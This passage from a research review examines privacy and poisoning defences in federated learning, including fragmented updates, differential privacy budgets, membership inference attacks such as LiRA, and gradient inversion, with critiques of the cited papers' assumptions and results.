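The privacy guarantee assumes that the server and the clients do not collude. The first forwarder of a good update learns who wrote it when the author sends the double hash, and the server can decrypt the update, so together they can link the update to its author. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues consider collusion implausible because clients know each other only by pseudonyms and would stop helping a server they knew was malicious.

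That argument does not cover a server that secretly runs some of the clients. The server could raise their reputations by declaring their updates good. Clients choose their first forwarder at random, so if the server ran 1% of the candidates, a client would have a 63% chance of choosing one of the server's at least once in 100 rounds.

### Fragmented federated learning

A year later, Jebreel and colleagues, from the same group, acknowledged a more basic problem, that the co-utility protocol only breaks the link between an update and its author. The server still receives the whole update and can use it for membership inference or to reconstruct the training data. A reconstructed photograph or message may identify its owner even if the update does not.

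They therefore proposed that clients swap parts of their updates in pairs before sending them. Suppose one client has (1, 2, 3, 4) and another has (5, 6, 7, 8), and they swap the second and fourth entries. They then send (1, 6, 3, 8) and (5, 2, 7, 4). The average is (3, 4, 5, 6) before and after the swap, because every number keeps its position in the list.

The two clients use a standard key exchange to agree on a secret random pattern for swapping about half of their parameters. The chance that any given 20 of a client's parameters all stay in the update it sends is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. Each client also hides its parameters from its partner with random numbers that only the server can remove, and only after the two updates have been mixed.

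Mixing creates a security problem, because one attacker can spoil two updates, its own and its partner's. Jebreel and colleagues address this with global and local reputations. The server scores each mixed update by how close its length is to the median and how closely its last layer points in the median direction. The score changes the sender's global reputation, which determines whether the server selects that client again and how much weight its updates get. The server also reports the score to the client, which uses it to adjust the local reputation it keeps for its partner. An attacker that sends clean updates to the server but passes poisoned fragments to other clients will eventually find no honest partners.

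The design assumes attackers make up at most 20% of clients. Jebreel and colleagues, like Shejwalkar and colleagues, doubt that larger shares occur in practice. The method also gives no weight to clients whose reputation is at or below the first quartile, roughly the bottom quarter. An honest client with unusual data could easily fall in that group, even if there are no attackers.

### Results on four data sets

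Jebreel and colleagues tested the system on MNIST, CIFAR10, census records (Adult) and film reviews (IMDB), with attackers making up 20% of the participants. For the label-flipping tests, the table gives the final model's accuracy on the relabelled class. For fragmented learning, the attackers mixed a poisoned fragment with an honest one and sent the result to the server.

| Method | Adult | MNIST | CIFAR10 | IMDB |
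| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average, no attack | 39.06 | 95.43 | 70.73 | 87.16 |
| Plain average | 10.98 | 93.39 | 53.82 | 63.61 |
| Median | 31.28 | 93.48 | 58.01 | 59.92 |
| Multi-Krum | 39.34 | 95.33 | 42.60 | 39.05 |
| FoolsGold | 39.72 | 95.14 | 67.41 | 86.86 |
| Fragmented learning | 39.66 | 95.33 | 68.90 | 86.64 |

FoolsGold, an earlier defence that looks for suspiciously similar updates, does about as well as fragmented learning, but it has to see the original updates, and it failed when the attackers sent random noise. Overall accuracy on CIFAR10 then fell to 9.02%, compared with 79.74% under fragmented learning and 80.77% without an attack. The clients had similar data in all these tests, and Jebreel and colleagues left backdoors and dissimilar data to future work.

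Computation takes little time. With 100 clients and a network of 15 million parameters, mixing took each client 1.3 seconds, and decryption and aggregation took the server 8.6 seconds, compared with 27.9 seconds for Multi-Krum on ordinary updates. Communication is a larger burden, because each client sends or receives six full-size messages instead of two. At average mobile speeds, this raises the time per round from 70 to 287 seconds. An increase of about fourfold is hard to call marginal, although Jebreel and colleagues do.

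Unlinkable updates and fragmented learning also require clients to be able to communicate with each other. In his July 2025 slides, Domingo-Ferrer still recommends both methods when this is possible. The survey had listed the same requirement as a disadvantage of secure aggregation.

### What the server can recover from mixed updates

To test privacy, Jebreel and colleagues ran the gradient inversion attack of Geiping and colleagues on mixed updates. It produced only noise, both for single images and for batches of eight. But that attack is designed for a whole update from one client. The theoretical arguments of Jebreel and colleagues also concern attacks designed for whole updates, so they do not rule out an attacker who first tries to undo the mixing.

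If the server colludes with a client's exchange partner, they can easily undo the mixing. The partner knows the swapping pattern and the server can read both mixed updates, (1, 6, 3, 8) and (5, 2, 7, 4), so they can restore both original updates exactly. Jebreel and colleagues assume that attackers do not control the server, and they do not analyse this case. A server that secretly ran some of the clients could use the same method, and it would then have the victim's entire update and know the sender's pseudonym.

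The protocol as written may also reveal the pattern without an accomplice. Before mixing, each client multiplies its parameters by its number of records, so that clients with more data count for more. Suppose a shared parameter is 2.0 and training barely changes it. A client with 100 records then contributes a value near 200, and a client with 300 records contributes a value near 600. The server knows the parameters from before training, so it can tell which client most values came from and sort them back into two updates. Jebreel and colleagues divided the data evenly among clients in their experiments, which would have hidden this problem. Giving every client the same weight would prevent it, but the average would then no longer favour clients with more data.

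Equal weights would not stop text models from leaking words. If neither client used a word, its row in the embedding table stays the same after mixing. If either did, each mixed update contains about half of that client's changes to the row. The server can therefore still list the words the two clients used between them, although it can no longer tell directly which client used each word.

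## Differential privacy and the doubts about privacy attacks, 2021 to 2026

Clients can add noise to their updates to provide differential privacy, a formal guarantee that limits how much any single record can affect what an attacker sees. In the survey, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues rejected it because they judged the loss of accuracy too great. Domingo-Ferrer has since argued that many privacy attacks are too weak to justify that loss.

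### What epsilon means

A procedure M with random outputs satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two data sets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

If ε (epsilon) is 0, each output is as likely with the record as without it, so the output reveals nothing about the record. If ε is 1, one record can multiply the probability of an output by at most about 2.7. If ε is 8, the limit is about 2,981.

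In *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy*, Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues (2022) explain these values through randomised response, a survey technique. A person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and lies otherwise. At an ε of 1, 73% of answers are true, so each person can plausibly deny their answer. At an ε of 8, a person lies about once in 3,000 answers, which gives hardly any protection.

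The noise must grow with the largest change that one record can make to the result, and also as ε shrinks. Gradients have no natural upper limit, so the usual training algorithm, DP-SGD, first clips them, shortening any record's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, and then adds noise.

### Adding up the rounds

Each round reveals a little more about the same data. Under simple composition, the ε values of the rounds add up, so a total ε of 1 over 100 rounds leaves 0.01 per round. Each round then needs 100 times as much noise as a single release with an ε of 1. The survey cites experiments in which accuracy fell significantly even with ε values between 30 and 100.

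This calculation assumes that a client takes part in every round. A client's total grows only when it sends an update, which under the survey's own 1% sampling happens in one round in 100 on average. If the server limited each client to two rounds, each update could have an ε of 0.5.

Researchers have also found tighter ways to calculate the total ε. In 2016, Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant, which makes use of the fact that each training step sees only a random sample of the records. Methods of this kind allow a small probability, δ, that the guarantee fails, and in return the total can grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps. For 10,000 steps with an ε of 0.01 each, simple addition gives 100, while a standard bound with a δ of 0.00001 gives about 5.8, even without the benefit of sampling. For 100 steps, the same bound gives 0.49 instead of 1.

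Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia (2020) reply in *The Limits of Differential Privacy* that the resulting ε values are still too large. Abadi and colleagues kept ε between 2 and 8, whereas the usual recommendation is at most 1. Even so, accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 86% to 73% at an ε of 8, and to 67% at 2. Their δ was also close to one divided by the number of records, which could permit publishing a few people's records in full. By 2017, Apple was reportedly using an ε of 6 on its computers and 14 on its phones. Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, called values as high as 14 pointless, and Domingo-Ferrer extends that judgement to 8 in his 2025 slides.

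A small ε may also give a person little protection if it applies only to single records. If a phone holds a year of its owner's heart-rate measurements, hiding the effect of one measurement does little to protect the owner. Central differential privacy hides the contribution of a whole client instead. The server clips each client's update and adds noise to the combined result, so clients must trust the server with their exact updates.

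### Noise compared with dropout

The 2022 review tested whether methods that need less computation could protect people as well as adding noise does. Membership inference works best on an overfitted model, one that performs much better on its training data than on new data. Two standard remedies for overfitting are dropout, which randomly disables connections during training, and L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights.

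Blanco-Justicia and colleagues measured the attacker's advantage, which is the share of members an attack correctly identifies minus the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members. Zero is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Each cell gives accuracy on new data in per cent, then the attacker's advantage:

| Training method | Adult | MNIST | CIFAR10 | CIFAR10, pretrained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
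| No protection | 84.4 / 0.131 | 98.1 / 0.577 | 67.4 / 0.642 | 85.2 / 0.467 |
| Dropout, with L2 on CIFAR10 | 84.5 / 0.085 | 98.4 / 0.188 | 71.8 / 0.099 | 84.3 / 0.132 |
| Noise, ε = 1 | 80.9 / 0.082 | 90.9 / 0.153 | 37.8 / 0.10 | 79.1 / 0.160 |
| Noise, ε = 8 | 82.0 / 0.099 | 91.7 / 0.190 | 44.0 / 0.09 | 81.7 / 0.128 |
| Noise, ε about 480 | 82.8 / 0.079 | 93.4 / 0.188 | 49.9 / 0.10 | 83.8 / 0.128 |

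The dropout rate was 75% for Adult, 50% for MNIST and 25% for the two CIFAR10 models. Dropout and regularisation reduced the advantage about as much as noise did, and gave much better accuracy on CIFAR10. Training with noise took 15 to 40 times as long. The researchers trained these models centrally. They expect the conclusions to hold for federated learning, but say membership attacks may be easier there when clients' data differ.

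The attacker's measured advantage hardly changes between an ε of 1 and one of about 480. The review also cites a theorem that the advantage cannot exceed e^ε − 1, which is 0.12 for its most heavily protected models, yet it measured 0.201 for one of them on MNIST. A likely reason is that the review reports the highest result from many attacks on many subsets of the data, and the highest of many noisy measurements will be above zero even if nothing leaks. The experiment clearly shows that noise reduced accuracy, but its advantage figures cannot be used to rank the protected models by privacy.

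### Protecting the most exposed people

A low average can also hide a serious leak. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, illustrate this with a contrived defence that reveals whether one particular person is in the data and nothing about anyone else. If the evaluation covers 50,000 records, the attacker's advantage is at most 1/50,000, so the defence looks almost perfect even though it gives that person no privacy.

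They therefore added unusual records, called canaries, that imitate the most vulnerable people in a data set, and measured the leak only on these. They also adapted the attack to each defence. Earlier evaluations of the five defences they studied had underestimated the leak by a factor of about ten. A carefully tuned version of DP-SGD protected the canaries better than all five, at a similar accuracy of at least 88% on CIFAR10. The five defences did not include plain dropout or L2 regularisation, so this result does not overturn the 2022 comparison. It does show that the 2022 review tested a weak version of differential privacy, since none of its noisy models trained from scratch exceeded 50% on CIFAR10.

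The tuned version used too little noise to give a meaningful formal guarantee. This supports Domingo-Ferrer's complaint that what people call differential privacy is often just added noise, whose effect they have to measure. Aerni and colleagues accept that description but argue that the noise is still a good practical defence.

In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025), Domingo-Ferrer objects that random canaries are likely to be outliers and so give a pessimistic picture. But someone with a rare disease is also an outlier, and the same paper describes unusual combinations of attributes as more sensitive than common ones. The pessimistic test therefore seems the right one for deciding whether a model is safe for everyone in its data. A formal guarantee with a small ε also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas the failure of one attack doesn't show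 that others would fail.

### Noise and poisoning

Noise can also make poisoning harder. Clipping limits how far one client can move the model, and noise can mask what remains of a malicious change. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2022), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, tested this with 2,400 clients classifying handwritten characters. The server sampled 1% of them in each round, and one attacker planted a backdoor. Without a defence, the backdoor worked 88% of the time. Clipping alone (norm bounding) reduced this to 37%. At ε = 3, noise added by the clients reduced it to 10% and noise added by the server to 6%, with a limited loss of accuracy.

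The result for client noise depends on the attacker adding noise too. When only honest clients added it, the backdoor could work better than with no noise. This case is probably more realistic, because a malicious client has little reason to weaken its own update. Noise added by the server avoids this problem, because no client can opt out. Client noise also failed to stop the tailored attacks mentioned earlier from doing serious damage.

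### Domingo-Ferrer's argument in 2025

Domingo-Ferrer thinks European regulation treats releasing a trained model as almost as dangerous as releasing its training data. He argues that this leads companies to adopt defences that make their models less accurate and less competitive. His paper examines what each type of attack could reveal about a person and contains no new experiments.

In his main example, Alice knows a few facts about her neighbour Neil, such as his age and job, and wants to know whether a model was trained on his record. If the training data are only a sample of the population, a matching record may belong to somebody else, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data cover everyone, Alice learns nothing by finding that Neil is included. She might still learn his income in that case, but only if everyone who matches his description has a similar income.

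The argument is convincing when Alice knows only a few facts. But membership attacks usually assume that the attacker has the complete record. Many people may share Neil's age and job, but probably nobody shares his full medical history or his photograph. If every patient in the data has the same illness, finding Neil's record there reveals his diagnosis, even if the data are only a small sample of all patients. Domingo-Ferrer acknowledges that membership can reveal a diagnosis. Even an uncertain inference can do harm, since an insurer might act on an 80% probability.

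He considers property inference even less worrying, because it usually reveals a fact about the data set as a whole. For example, an attacker might discover that a company trained an image generator mainly on pictures of white men. This could embarrass the company, but it would reveal little about any of the men pictured.

Domingo-Ferrer's argument about reconstruction depends on whether the attacker can see gradients. An attacker without them has to guess possible records and run a membership test on each. If a record contains 64 bits of information, this is as hard as guessing a 64-bit cryptographic key. Gradient inversion avoids the guessing, but he argues that the attacker cannot confirm the result without the original data, since a convincing picture of a face might not be from the training set.

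### Thirteen attacks and five conditions

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, applied this reasoning to 13 influential membership attacks, which earlier papers had tested in 61 combinations of attack and data set. They set five conditions for a real threat and counted how often published experiments met them:

| Condition | How often it was met |
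| --- | --- |
| The data cover a whole population, and a match would reveal a sensitive fact with certainty | No data set covered a whole population |
| Accuracy on training data is at most 10 points above accuracy on new data | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information |
| The model's accuracy is within 5% of the best known | 12 of the 50 combinations with enough information |
| At least 95% of the people identified as members really are, if 10% of all candidates are members | 16 of 61 combinations |
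| The attack does not have a high computing cost, for example from training two or more extra models | 5 of 13 attacks |

No attack met the last four conditions together. The 10% assumption matters because many evaluations use equal numbers of members and non-members. If p is the share of candidates who are members, the share of positive results that are correct is

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

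where TPR is the share of members the attack identifies and FPR the share of non-members it wrongly identifies. LiRA, one of the strongest attacks, trains up to 256 imitation models with and without a record and then checks which group the real model resembles. On a set of shopping records, it identified 4.1% of members and 0.1% of non-members. With equal numbers, 97.6% of its positive results are correct. If only 10% of candidates are members, this falls to 82%.

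The first condition does not distinguish strong attacks from weak ones. By the review's own reasoning, membership is already known when the data cover everyone, so no membership attack could both meet the condition and reveal anything new. The second and third conditions describe the models that researchers chose to attack, so a published experiment that fails them does not show whether the attack would work on a better model. On Texas hospital records, the kind of data that people worry about, LiRA labeled 33.2% of members and 0.1% of non-members as members, so about 97% of its positive results would be correct even if only 10% of candidates were members.

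Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), with Khalil and Domingo-Ferrer, provide more direct evidence in a second paper from the group, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. They ran LiRA with 256 imitation models against models trained to avoid overfitting, and the attacker had to set its threshold without using the target's training data. The attack became much weaker, and its positive results were often far less reliable. Starting from a pretrained model weakened the attack further and improved the model's accuracy. The records that LiRA marked as most vulnerable also changed a good deal from one training run to the next. This makes it harder for a company to identify the people it should protect, and it is little reassurance to someone exposed by the one model the company releases.

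### Attackers inside federated learning

Both 2026 papers study attackers who can only query a finished model, but participants in federated learning see more. In an experiment with four clients on CIFAR100, Naseri and colleagues found that a malicious client could correctly judge membership 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Noise added by the clients, with an ε of 8.6, reduced this to 55%. Domingo-Ferrer calls ε values in this range pointless. They are nearly pointless as a guarantee, but in this experiment the noise removed most of the attack's advantage over guessing.

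Domingo-Ferrer makes an explicit exception for property inference in federated learning. If a phone trains on its owner's health measurements, a property of the data is also a property of the owner. Naseri and colleagues found that noise added by clients did not stop property inference, because it hides individual records but many records share the property. With ten clients and noise added by the server at an ε of 8.1, the attack's accuracy fell only from 87% to 85%. At an ε of 4.7, the model's accuracy on its own task was only 57%.

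Noise reduces accuracy less when there are more clients. In results collected by the 2022 review, an ε of 8 reduced accuracy on MNIST from 97% to 78% with 100 clients whose data differed, but only from 99% to 96% with 10,000. The review suggests that clients in so large a group may already be safe without noise, and Domingo-Ferrer's slides say that they need no real protection. This is reasonable if the attacker is another client, who sees only the combined model, but it does not apply to a server that receives every update separately.

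Such a server can also attempt gradient inversion, which Domingo-Ferrer says is restricted in practice to federated and other decentralised learning. His objection that nobody can confirm the result is weaker here. In *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2025) count an attack as successful once the gradient of the reconstructed data is close enough to the one the client shared, a test that does not require the original data. Different batches can produce similar average gradients, so a close match does not always prove that the reconstruction is correct. But in the simple networks covered by the theorem of Geiping and colleagues, only one input fits a single record's gradient.

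Real conditions can also help the attacker. Wei and colleagues report that updates from early rounds reveal the most, so training may expose clients' data before the model is well trained. They therefore recommend changing the amount of noise during training instead of keeping it constant. Large batches usually protect clients, but phones often hold examples from only one or two classes, and in that situation attackers have recovered whole batches of 16 faces or digits.
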